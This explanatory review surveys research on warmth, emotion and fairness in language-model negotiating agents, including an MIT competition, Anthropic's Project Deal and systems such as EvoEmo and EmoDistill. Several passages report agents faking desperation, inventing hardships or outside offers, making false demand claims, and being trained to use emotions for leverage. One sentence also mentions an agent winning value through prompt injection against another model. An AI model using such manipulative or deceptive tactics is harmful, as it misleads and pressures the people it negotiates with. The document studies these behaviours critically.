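Thanks and questions could affect a negotiation differently. A landlord's agent that asks why the tenant wants a short lease may find a trade that suits both sides, as negotiators who took the other side's perspective did in Galinsky's experiments. Thanking the tenant changes only the tone of the conversation. The researchers linked each feature to the warmth of the prompt, but that doesn't establish which features kept negotiations going. They also didn't count sentences such as "I understand how hard this is for you",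 so the results provide little evidence about displays of empathy in particular.

After each negotiation, a model rated the experience from the other side's position. Warm agents got better ratings, but nearly all of the advantage came from having reached a deal. Among completed deals, 50 more points of warmth raised the rating by at most 0.03, when the typical rating was about 5.7. The ratings therefore give little evidence that warmth worked because the other agents liked it. However, the ratings of completed deals were so alike that they may have been too crude to register a difference in manner. They do correspond to human judgements to some degree. When a model rated 228 negotiations from the transcripts, its ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of the people who had taken part.

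### Therapist 2.0 and The Art of the Deal

The prompt for an agent called Therapist 2.0 begins with instructions to build rapport above all else: "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist." The agent should mirror what the other side says, name their emotions, compliment them and ask about their lives. Much of this is the tactical empathy that Voss recommends. The prompt then instructs the agent to use whatever it learns to get "every drop of value" from the negotiation, open with an extreme offer and never reveal its own alternative to a deal. GPT-4.5 scored the prompt 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

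The document plainly shows that the entrant wanted sympathy to get information, and wanted that information to get a better price.

In a published transcript, Therapist 2.0 asks $150 for the chair, and the buyer mentions the store's $120 price and a tight budget. The agent replies that it completely understands how challenging a tight budget can be, then asks for $130. When the buyer says the chair would go in the living room, the agent praises this vision and asks for $128. They settle at $126 with a small cushion included, $6 more than the store charges for a similar chair. The prompt had told the agent to offer something other than money before giving up on a deal, and the cushion may have come only from that instruction.

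The entrant behind The Art of the Deal asked for an agent modelled on Donald Trump that would lie, threaten, make personal attacks and disregard fairness. The agent scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. In its published transcript, it opens at $150 and calls the buyer's offers laughable. It also reveals its own limit by mentioning twice that the store would pay only $40 for the chair. The buyer eventually offers $120, which would give the seller the entire $80 surplus, but the agent insists on $140 and the buyer leaves for the store.

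MIT Sloan reports that these results were typical. Other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 did well at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and leaving a good impression.

The sellers differed in price as well as tone, so the outcomes can't be attributed to kindness alone. The cruel seller held out for $140 and lost the sale, but a courteous seller should have lost it at that price too, because the buyer could get another chair for $120. Therapist 2.0 came down to $126, and its buyer was willing to overpay slightly.

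### What else a warm prompt contains

Across the whole competition, warm and cold agents may also have differed in more than tone. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents along with everything else in their prompts, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones. The rules stated that the impression an agent left would count, and an entrant who read them carefully would both ask for friendliness and give sensible advice about offers. An agent called Loser had the single instruction "Be the worst negotiator possible" and scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. This one entry can't have produced the overall pattern, but it shows that a low warmth score can accompany bad bargaining for reasons unrelated to manner.

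The overall winner, NegoMate, was designed mainly around preparation. Its prompt made it work through its goals, limits and likely concessions before making an offer. One of the agents that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection, which tricks another model with planted instructions.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose a controlled experiment, which the competition was not. Researchers would set each agent's warmth and dominance themselves, check that its messages matched the settings, and pair every combination with every other. They warn that a step from 60 to 70 on a warmth or dominance scale may not equal a step from 70 to 80, and that different models may express the same setting differently.

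Random assignment would solve the problem of careful and careless entrants, but experiments with assigned personalities suggest that an agent told to be warm would still make more generous offers. In a refund negotiation in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents with high agreeableness had conceded more than 40 percent by the final turns, while those with low agreeableness stayed below 10 percent for most of the conversation. The agreeable agents also reached agreement more often.

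In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) gave agents personas and had them negotiate the sale of an item that cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer. Cooperative sellers sold for 43.9 on average, compared with 47.5 for sellers with no persona and 56.0 for competitive ones. Agents told to beg and exaggerate their neediness paid about 4 units less than agents with no persona when buying, but got no more when selling.

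The human evidence on warmth is also mixed. Vaccaro and Curhan cite Jeong, Minson, Yeomans and Gino, who found that communicating warmly led to worse economic results in bargaining over a fixed sum. They also cite Barry and Friedman, who found that agreeable and outgoing people were at a disadvantage when haggling over a single issue but not when there were trades to discover. The first finding fits the completed table sales, in which warmer agents earned less. The second fits less well, because warmer agents also earned less in completed contract negotiations, which did offer such trades. They earned more overall only because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

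The risk of a breakdown depends on each side's alternatives. Curhan, who helped run the competition, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side is much more powerful, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. The competition didn't test this. Its agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they couldn't acquire a reputation for ruthlessness or earn trust through warmth from one negotiation to the next.

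The results also call for caution because they come from a small model from 2024. In one transcript, a seller called Mr. Nice Guy asks $100 for the chair and mentions some unexpected expenses. The buyer answers that a store sells similar chairs for $120 and asks for a price closer to that, even though it would mean paying more. A few kind words might also be unusually effective at keeping agents negotiating when they lose track of their own interests like this. Stronger models may react differently. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in negotiations taken from an MBA course.

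### A cowboy buys a bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with more capable models and real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco, and its model Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then traded for a week on the company's messaging system with a budget of $100 each, and the employees couldn't intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, which the employees afterwards honoured in person.

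One employee, Rowan, asked for a very dramatic agent that would talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck" whose life would be much happier if he got the item. The agent advertised for a bicycle of any kind, called it a weary cowboy's last hope, and announced it had up to $100 to spend.

Another employee's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed some work, for around $75. The cowboy replied that he had walked holes in his boots and didn't have much. He conceded that $75 was fair for a bicycle in good shape, but pointed to the tyres and the latch and suggested that they "meet in the middle at $55". The seller offered to split the difference at $65, and the cowboy accepted, calling it a fair bargain.

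The cowboy presented $55 as a compromise with the seller's price of $75, but he hadn't yet named a price of his own. $55 would have been the midpoint if he had first bid $35. The seller treated $55 as an ordinary bid and proposed the midpoint between it and $75, which was $65. If he had bid $35 and she had split the difference, the price would have been $55, but a bid that low might also have ended the conversation.

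The cowboy's plea of poverty was weak because he had already told everyone that he could spend $100. It was also a joke, and a reader who knows that the boots and the dusty trails are invented has no reason to change their estimate of how much he can spend. Mr. Nice Guy's unexpected expenses are a more serious case because a buyer could easily believe them.

The agent playing a cowboy paid $10 less than the asking price, but there is no way to tell how much of the discount, if any, came from pleading hardship. Its message also used flattery, mentioned two real defects and made a specific bid, and the seller had said from the start that the price was negotiable. A plain bid of $55 might have led to the same $65 price. Rowan may not have meant the persona to save money, since Rowan had only been asked for tips on using the marketplace. The agent played the same character when selling, and told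 prospective buyers of a toy dog about drought and dust storms.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and instructions, and only one counted for the real exchange. In another copy, a weaker model sold the same seller's bicycle to the same cowboy for $38. The price changed by $27 while the buyer's persona stayed the same, so we can't tell from the $65 sale alone how much the persona affected the price.

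### Aggressive instructions and stronger models

Other employees gave more conventional instructions. One wanted to seem nice to colleagues and not like a haggler, while another told his agent to negotiate hard and start with very low bids. Anthropic had Claude identify the people who asked for aggressive bargaining and compared their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers were not detectably more likely to sell an item. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for this shrank the difference to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

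These results don't rule out a useful effect. Judging by Anthropic's reported p-value (0.778), the estimate for buyers is compatible with anything from saving about $3.30 per item to paying about $4.50 extra. The median item sold for $12, so saving $3.30 would be considerable. People also chose their own instructions, as they did in the MIT competition, and those who asked for aggression may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found in 2025 that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

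The difference between models is better established, because Anthropic assigned the models to people at random. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less.

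Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence that model quality had an effect is stronger, but the data do not rule out a saving of $2.45 for aggressive buyers, so it is less certain that model quality had a much larger effect than the instructions. Stronger models also may not always bargain better. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that better models were not better at bargaining.

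People hardly noticed the difference between their agents. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. An agent can evidently get worse terms without its principal feeling cheated, so fairness ratings are a poor guide to who got the better deal. The survey also asked people to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

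## Agents assigned an emotion or trained to choose one

Rowan's cowboy pleaded hardship as a joke. Researchers have also instructed agents to beg or act angry to measure what it earns them, and some have built systems that learn from experience which emotion to show.

### Begging for better terms

The best-known result comes from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), which used a platform called NegotiationArena to have copies of GPT-4 play three games: a swap of two resources, an ultimatum game with several rounds of counteroffers, and the sale of an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. The first player to move always had an ordinary prompt. The other had an ordinary prompt, a "cunning" prompt with instructions to insult and humiliate its opponent, or a "desperate" prompt that read, "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to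 get more resources." Each pairing played each game 80 times.

Faking desperation raised the agent's payoff by about 20 percent. Insults were riskier. In the ultimatum game, the insulting player got the larger share in 82 percent of the games that had a winner, while an ordinary player in the same position almost never did. But many of the insulting player's games ended with no deal, and the win rate excludes those. Its average payoff was about $49 out of $100, much the same as the ordinary player's.

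The GPT-4 of the time was an easy opponent. It tended to propose the midpoint of the last two offers. When Bianchi and colleagues had it play a buyer who valued the item at about ten times what it cost the seller, it offered more than the seller's opening price in 41 percent of trials. An agent that raises the price against its own interest might also give in to many kinds of pressure.

Later work supports only part of the result. Jeon and colleagues ran a sale game with the same two values and found that begging helped buyers but not sellers. Cunning agents did about as well as desperate ones when buying and better when selling, averaging 55.1 compared with 47.5 for desperate sellers. The desperate agent in NegotiationArena's sale was always the buyer, so the two studies agree about desperate buyers.

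Newer models seem to resist begging better than they resist stubbornness. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested buyers against a seller that begged for a higher price, one that threatened and insulted them, and one that praised its own position and refused nearly every offer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 0.4 for surplus kept against the begging seller, about 0.13 against the insulting one and roughly zero against the stubborn one. Begging helped the seller least of the three tactics, but this comparison doesn't show whether it works better than bargaining plainly. A buyer trained specifically to bargain kept a positive surplus against all three sellers.

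### Thirty-six pairs of emotions

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned the buyer and the seller each anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness, or left emotion out of the agent's prompt, which made 36 combinations. The agents bargained over 350 real products, from groceries at $6 to a property at $12.5 million. Each model ran every combination three times per product with each of two budgets, for a total of 75,600 negotiations per model. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and the buyer and seller always used the same one.

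In each round the seller names a price and the buyer replies. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini classifies the reply as an acceptance, a final rejection, or continued bargaining. If the rounds run out, the negotiation counts as a deadlock.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Rejection | Deadlock | Average discount when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 17.4% |
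| Sadness | 6.4% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 55.7% | 31.2% | 8.0% |
| None | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 10.1% |

Happy buyers made almost twice as many deals as buyers with no assigned emotion, at slightly better prices. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, and their discounts were larger than those of happy buyers in all five models. Luca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reaching agreement and bargaining power.

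Fearful buyers did worse overall than happy ones. If a failed negotiation counts as saving nothing, fearful buyers saved about 0.6 percent of the retail price per attempt and happy buyers about 2.9 percent. The fearful buyers' average discount of 17.4 percent is also based partly on very few sales. With DeepSeek-R1, they made a deal in only 0.11 percent of negotiations, or about 14 of 12,600. The average discount on those sales was 24 percent, and it counts as much towards the overall average as each of the other models' averages, which cover hundreds of sales. With GPT-4o-mini, sellers sold to fearful buyers at an average of 4 percent below cost, despite instructions in their prompts not to sell at a loss.

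The seller's emotion had less effect on whether the two sides agreed. Deal rates ranged from 6 percent for angry sellers to 18 percent for surprised ones.

### Who ended the talks

One of the two budgets was 20 percent above the retail price. The other was 80 percent of the seller's wholesale cost, so a buyer might have $32 for a bicycle that the seller couldn't sell for less than $40. Luca and colleagues included the low budget to see whether agents would recognise an impossible deal. Half of all the negotiations should therefore have failed, and a buyer who rejected the deal in that half was acting correctly.

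If every deal had come from the half of the negotiations where agreement was possible, happy buyers would have agreed in about 58 percent of that half, buyers with no emotion in 31 percent, and angry buyers in fewer than 1 percent. These figures are approximate because agents sometimes broke their limits. Depending on the model, up to 1.8 percent of negotiations ended in a sale above the buyer's budget and up to 2.7 percent in a sale below the seller's cost.

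The rules also let only the buyer accept or reject, so a seller couldn't punish an angry buyer by walking away. When angry buyers failed to get a deal, it was mostly because they rejected the seller's offer or because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified their reply as a rejection. A buyer who writes "that price is a joke" may only be haggling, but the negotiation ends if the judge classifies it as a rejection. According to the appendix, the judge and human annotators agreed in 76 to 84 percent of cases involving anger, depending on the model.

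In the phone experiments with students, the computer made the same offers whether its notes were angry or happy, so any difference in the results had to come from the students' reactions. In *Deal Me Maybe*, the instruction to be angry changed the buyer's decisions as well as its messages. *Deal Me Maybe* is therefore good evidence of what happens to a principal who tells an agent to be angry, but much weaker evidence of how the other side responds to angry words.

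The sellers' concessions seem to offer more direct evidence on that. Sellers cut their prices by 12.7 percent per round when the buyer was angry and 4.5 percent when the buyer was happy. But negotiations with angry buyers lasted about 6 turns on average, and those with happy buyers about 14. If sellers make their biggest cuts early, a short negotiation will have a higher average cut per round whatever the buyer's mood. The percentages also appear to come from dividing an average concession in dollars by an average price. If so, a few expensive properties dominate them.

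The prompts could also have skewed the results, because they paired each emotion with advice. Anger came with "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value", which sounds like advice for a seller, and a buyer who follows it might make fewer deals without being angry. Luca and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the emotion alone. Angry buyers then made deals 0.41 percent of the time and happy buyers 28.9 percent, so the advice wasn't responsible for the difference. These models evidently treat the word "anger" as an instruction about how to bargain.

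### Evolving a sequence of emotions

An agent might do better to plead at first and show impatience later, but there are too many possible sequences of emotions to test one by one. With seven emotions to choose from for each of ten messages, there are more than 280 million.

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searches for good sequences of emotions with a method modelled on natural selection. Each candidate policy is a table of 49 probabilities. For each of seven states (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral), the table gives the chance that each of the seven will come next. Before each buyer message, the program draws the next emotion from the table and adds a line such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt.

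The search starts with 20 policies built from random sequences. Each policy bargains, and the program scores the result. Apart from a constant multiplier, the score is

reward = savings / (1 + log(number of rounds)),

or zero if there is no deal. Savings means the buyer's share of the range between the asking price and the seller's cost. Suppose the bicycle's seller asks for $90 and can go down to $40. A price of $60 saves the buyer $30 out of a possible $50, or 0.6, and if that takes six rounds the reward is 0.21. Haggling until round twelve for a price of $55 would earn 0.20, so the program slightly prefers the quicker, dearer deal.

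The program is more likely to select sequences from policies with higher rewards. It splices those sequences together, changes some of the emotions at random, and calculates new probabilities from the results. It repeats this for five generations, keeping the best quarter of the policies unchanged each time.

Long and colleagues tested the evolved buyers on 20 Craigslist listings, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each playing buyer and seller in all nine pairings. The evolved buyers saved the most in every pairing and almost always reached a deal. In one series of runs, average savings rose from 11 percent after one generation to 42 percent after five.

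Buyers that stayed angry or disgusted throughout often got better prices than buyers with no emotion, but were more likely to lose the deal. Which emotions worked depended on the seller. GPT-5-mini conceded more to angry or disgusted buyers and DeepSeek to sad or fearful ones, while Gemini hardly responded to any constant emotion.

The evolved buyers had an advantage in this test because they had practised against the same sellers. The buyers they were compared with either had no emotional prompt or kept to one emotion. The test didn't include a buyer whose emotions changed at random, so it isn't clear how much of the evolved buyers' success came from a good sequence of emotions and how much from variety. The search also tuned how random the buyer's wording was, and the published buyer prompt includes the instruction "Use emotional tactics to influence seller".

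In one transcript, a buyer pleads for a lower price on a $120 chandelier, offering $60 "with a heavy sigh" and later saying that paying $85 would mean skipping meals this month. The prompt template has places for a target price and an emotion but doesn't describe the buyer's circumstances, so the model made up the detail about meals. The seller comes down to $100. The buyer then asks for $92 and, later in the same message, accepts $96 as if the seller had offered it. The seller replies that it accepts "your offer of $100", and the buyer, in tears of gratitude, agrees to pay $100.

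*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes an agent that chooses emotions during the negotiation without prior training. Three components each recommend an emotion. One uses a table of payoffs for pairs of emotions, another learns from rewards, and the third is a language model that assesses psychological plausibility. A coordinator gives more weight to components whose recommendations have worked. In debt collection, this barely improved the score, which was 14.8 compared with 14.5 for the same model without emotional guidance. Each figure was uncertain by several points either way.

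EmoMAS also measured manipulation, with GPT-5 as the judge. In simulated disaster rescues with a survivor who applied pressure, the manipulation rate was 62 percent when the emotions came from the payoff table, 51 percent when they came from the coordinator, and 42 percent when they came from the plausibility adviser alone. Choosing emotions for their payoff seems to have made the agents more manipulative than choosing emotions that fit the conversation.

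### Learning which emotion to show and how to word it

In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model to select the emotion and another to write the message, because an agent that picks the right emotion can still express it badly. Their main setting is debt collection. In one case, a creditor wants payment within 12 days and the debtor proposes 159. The other settings are negotiations over the wait for a rescue team, the wait for surgery, and a student's bedtime.

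The training begins with 8,000 negotiations in which Qwen3.5-Plus, a large Chinese model, plays both creditor and debtor, negotiating each of 80 debts 100 times. For each message, the creditor is assigned an emotion chosen at random from 28, which range from admiration to remorse. The debtor's prompt stays neutral. Because the emotions are random, the records fairly represent what tends to follow each one.

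The program then gives every negotiation a score, called its return:

return = sum over turns of w × (debtor's concession − creditor's concession), plus 2 for a deal or minus 2 for a failure.

Concessions count as fractions of the opening gap, here 147 days. If the debtor comes down from 159 days to 100 and the creditor goes up from 12 to 25, their concessions are 0.40 and 0.09, a difference of 0.31. The weight w falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 30 turns, so early concessions count for more. The return rewards closing the deal far more than getting good terms, because a deal scores 4 more than a failure, while a debtor who moved all the way to the creditor's target would add at most about 1.

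The selector learns two estimates from these records. Q is the expected return after showing a particular emotion at a particular point in a negotiation, and V is the general value of that point. The selector then picks each emotion with a probability proportional to exp(β × (Q − V)), where β controls how strongly it favours emotions with higher Q. When β is 3, it picks an emotion about 4.5 times as often as one whose Q is 0.5 lower.

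A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns to word the creditor's messages. Qwen3.5-Plus first rates each message from 1 to 10. The small model then learns to imitate the best quarter, ranked by this rating plus half the negotiation's return. Further training makes highly rated messages more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, while limiting how far the model drifts from what it learned by imitation.

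Under the rating instructions, messages score higher if they stay firm while acknowledging the debtor's genuine constraints, and lower if their language is "over-empathetic". How sympathetic the finished agent's messages are therefore reflects both what its designers think good bargaining sounds like and what worked.

When the agent negotiates, the selector picks an emotion, a short description of it goes into the prompt, and the small model writes the message. In one published example, the creditor first writes angrily, demanding payment within 24 days and threatening legal action. The debtor apologises and asks for 152 days. In the next message, the creditor is "genuinely confused" about how 152 days fits with the debtor's promise to act responsibly.

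Long and colleagues record this as a settlement at 24 days after three rounds, but the debtor asks for 152 days in its only message. They record another example as a settlement at 10 days after four rounds, although the debtor refuses to pay within 45 days in the fourth message. A mediator decides when the two sides have agreed, and these examples suggest that it sometimes declares an agreement they haven't reached. If that happens often, the reported success rates are too high.

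### Taking the emotion away

The main measure, utility, is how far the final agreement moves from the other side's opening position toward the agent's own target, as a share of the gap between them. A failed negotiation scores zero. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over 20 test scenarios in each setting.

| Setting | Large model, no emotion | Large model, random emotions | Large model, learned selector | Full EmoDistill (small model) | EmoDistill without emotions |
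|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 5.0 | 40.6 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 38.4 |
| Disaster rescue | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 64.2 |
| Surgery | 35.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 23.7 |
| Bedtime | 45.9 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 52.6 | 45.9 |

The gain in debt collection is very large, but random emotions alone give the large model more than half of it. One likely reason is that each emotion's description also suggests how to behave. The description of anger calls for firm and assertive language, and the one for disapproval calls for saying outright that the offer is unacceptable. A model trained to be accommodating may benefit from almost any instruction that lets it refuse.

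Choosing the emotion carefully helped further in debt negotiations but not in disaster rescue. In surgery scheduling, the learned selector scored zero, while random emotions scored 30. The full system scored 10 points higher than the plain large model in surgery scheduling, but this could easily be chance, because there were only 20 scenarios and results varied widely between them.

Long and colleagues tested what emotion contributes by removing it from both training and use. In debt collection, utility fell from 72.2 to 38.4. The deals were about as good without emotion (77, compared with 80), but the agent reached a deal only 50 percent of the time instead of 90. In disaster rescue, removing emotion more than doubled the score. Averaged over the four settings, the agent scored 50 with emotions and 43 without.

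Even the fall in debt collection isn't an exact measure of the value of emotion, because removing the descriptions also removed hints about how to bargain. The model without emotions was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on messages written under emotional instructions but wasn't given those instructions. Long and colleagues point out that it had to average over very different styles, with nothing to indicate when each was appropriate.

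A fairer test would be to replace the 28 emotions with 28 unemotional tactics, such as "reject the offer and repeat your deadline", and train a selector to choose among them. If that agent did as well as the one that chooses emotions, emotions would be useful mainly as names for tactics.

### Rewarded for results

EvoEmo and EmoDistill are clear cases of instrumental use in the training sense, because their rewards depend on prices, concessions and deals. Neither rewards sincerity, emotion that suits the occasion, or a good outcome for the other side. If the debt collector comes to favour fear followed by anger, it does so because negotiations with that sequence had high returns, and no prompt has to specify the sequence.

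That shows why the emotions are there, but not that the emotional words affected the outcome. The return is calculated for a whole negotiation, so it can't separate the effect of an angry tone from that of a tight deadline in the same sentence.

It also doesn't show that the agent plans to influence anyone. EvoEmo chooses the next emotion from a table of probabilities that depend only on the current emotion. They are the same whether the seller has just dropped the price by $500 or refused to move, so the agent can't time an emotion for when the seller seems weak. EmoDistill's selector does respond to the state of the negotiation, but it has learned only which of 28 labels tended to precede high returns. The model that writes the message receives the emotion as an instruction.

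The underlying language model may still predict how its words will affect the other side, but these scores wouldn't show it. EvoEmo reports sellers who made false claims about demand or warned that the price would go up within five rounds, and it attributes this to the optimisation. However, its experiments evolved only the buyers' emotions. A simpler explanation seems to be that the sellers' prompt promised them a 10 percent commission and their model had been trained on plenty of sales talk.

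### New opponents, and people

A policy that exploits one model's habits may fail against another. EmoDistill's debt collector trained on negotiations with Qwen3.5-Plus but scored 68.9 against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which it had not trained against. Without training, the same small model scored 28 and 36, respectively. The trained collector also scored 65 in 100 further debt cases against DeepSeek-V3, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky selection of 20 cases.

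Against Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, the trained agent scored 13, less than the untrained model's 18. With the learned selector but its original wording, the small model scored 62. The choice of emotions seems to have carried over to this opponent, while the wording learned from conversations with a large model did not. Two copies of the fully trained agent, playing creditor and debtor, agreed only 15 percent of the time.

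The training also carried over poorly to some other subjects. When negotiating bedtimes, the agent trained on debts scored 10, while the large model with no training in emotions scored 46.

None of the three systems negotiated with a human in these experiments. Long and colleagues caution that their results aren't evidence of how people would judge such an agent, and say that nobody should use it to manipulate people. In the animated-character experiments, anger had little effect on people who believed that a program was producing it, so a collector's anger may affect debtors less if they know the collector is software than if they think it is a person. Real debtors can also complain to a regulator or pay another creditor first, while the simulated ones could only keep talking.

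## Fairness and empathy that agents show without being told to

Therapist 2.0 was sympathetic because its prompt asked for sympathy, and EmoDistill's debt collector showed emotions because training rewarded the deals that followed them. Many agents have no such instruction or reward. Their prompts give them a goal, such as earning as much as possible, and leave the wording to the model. These agents still appeal to fairness quite often, and it is harder to say why.

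### A shared pool of resources

The most detailed count of unprompted fairness appeals comes from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), in which pairs of agents buy resources from a common pool. A round might offer 10 units of wood at $1, 10 of stone at $1.50 and 6 of gold at $3. Each agent has $18 and can buy at most two kinds of resource. Agents use these resources to complete private projects, such as one that turns three units of stone into 9 points. Unspent money is worth nothing.

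The agents send up to five messages each and then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both score zero for the round. A game lasts four rounds.

Yao and colleagues prompted each agent to maximise its own total reward and didn't mention fairness. The prompt's sample reply includes the private thought "I should bluff", so it isn't quite neutral about tactics. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing, including each model with itself, over 720 games and 2,880 rounds in total. They kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information, so poor results don't simply reflect bad arithmetic.

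At least one agent appealed to fairness in 17.4 percent of rounds, and threats appeared in 2.4 percent, according to a language model that labelled the transcripts. Fairness appeals were about twice as common in rounds that fell short of the best joint score (23.6 percent) as in rounds that reached it (11.9 percent). The appeals may not have caused the lower scores. Agents have more reason to discuss fairness when they both want the same stone, which is also when a good plan is hardest to find.

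### What an equal split can cost

In 12.5 percent of rounds, both agents ordered the same quantity of a shared resource. In almost half of those rounds (48.8 percent), the joint score was below the best available. These rounds count as perfunctory fairness and made up 6.1 percent of all rounds. The rate was 7.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 6.7 percent for Qwen and 4.7 percent for GPT-5 mini.

One of the published scenarios shows how an equal split can waste value. Agent A earns 9 points for every three units of stone. Agent B earns 9 points for three units of stone and one of wood, or 4 points for two units of stone. Both can also use gold in projects that earn very little. The table gives the most each agent can score.

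| Stone for A | Stone for B | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 9 | 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 29 |

With five units each, A completes one project and has two units of stone that it can't use. The split is equal in stone but not in points, and it wastes 7 of the 29 points available. The split with the highest total gives nearly everything to one agent, but if the two took turns, each would average 14.5 points a round, more than either gets from the equal split. Agents rarely took turns. When the scenario stayed the same between rounds, the higher scorer changed only 16.3 percent of the time, and the lead alternated through all four rounds in 2.2 percent of games.

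In one published conversation, A proposes to take six units of stone and leave four. B asks for the reverse, explaining that six units would let it run a project twice for 18 points. A suggests five each, and B agrees. If this is the same scenario, as seems likely from B's figures, A could have scored 9 points with either four or five units, so its compromise lowered B's score by 5 points without raising its own.

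Equal splits may not have wasted value more often than other outcomes, though. Averaged over all pairings, about 48 percent of rounds missed the best joint score, or 32 percent excluding rounds in which the agents ordered too much. An equal split was about as likely as other outcomes to waste value if the count of wasteful equal splits includes rounds with excessive orders, and about one and a half times as likely if it doesn't.

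### A shortcut or a strategy

Yao and colleagues interpret perfunctory fairness as a shortcut. To find a better division, an agent has to ask about the other agent's projects, explain its own and work out a plan that suits both. Proposing an equal split avoids that work, sounds reasonable and seldom provokes an argument.

To test whether missing information caused the perfunctory fairness, they ran another 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini with both sides' projects listed in both prompts. The rate fell from 5.0 to 1.7 percent, or from about 24 rounds to 8 out of 480, and joint scores rose from 79.6 to 85.3 percent of the maximum. When the agents could see how much joint value an equal split would lose, they mostly avoided wasteful ones. But they didn't reach the best joint score any more often, partly because they became more likely to repeat a mediocre plan from the previous round.

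A strategic explanation also predicts that fall. An agent that used equal quantities to hide unequal gains, as people could in the hidden-stakes chip experiments, would no longer be able to hide them once both sides could see the projects.

The two explanations predict different things about who benefits. If agents propose equal splits strategically, the proposer should usually benefit, and should argue for equality when equality favours it but switch to need or contribution when it doesn't. If the split is a shortcut, it should hurt the proposer about as often as it helps. The published rates don't show who gained from the splits, but the compromise over the stone looks more like a shortcut.

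In 17.1 percent of rounds, an agent publicly committed to a plan and then did something else, which might seem better evidence of strategy. In one game, an agent proposes to buy eight units of wood and leave two for its partner, GPT-5 mini, which describes the proposal as fair in its private reasoning. The agent then orders all ten units so that it can run its best project twice. The partner orders its two units as agreed, the orders exceed the supply, and both score zero.

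Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia". In its private reasoning just before ordering, the agent recalls roughly how much stone its partner was going to buy, but not its own promise about the wood. An agent cheating deliberately would have expected its partner to order those two units and realised that it would lose the whole round by taking them.

### Friendly agents that ask few questions

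An agent that used empathy as a tactic would probably ask questions, because the answers could help it bargain. *LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four small OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) in the sale of a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times, with instructions similar to those given to the people.

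Active listening and empathetic probing made up 30 percent of the strategies people used, but less than 5 percent of those used by any model. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini relied more on building rapport and managing expectations, and were friendly without learning much about the other side. People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the seller none of the surplus. Some of the sellers played by models revealed their limits early, despite instructions not to.

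Some agents also invented an outside offer or another alternative to the deal. This happened in 7 percent of o4-mini's negotiations, 5 percent of GPT-4.1-nano's and 3 percent of the human ones. Differences this small could easily be chance. The models invented alternatives more often when the prompt left out details about the house and its neighbourhood. They may have been filling gaps in the story, like the chandelier buyer that made up skipped meals, although an invented offer is also a useful bluff.

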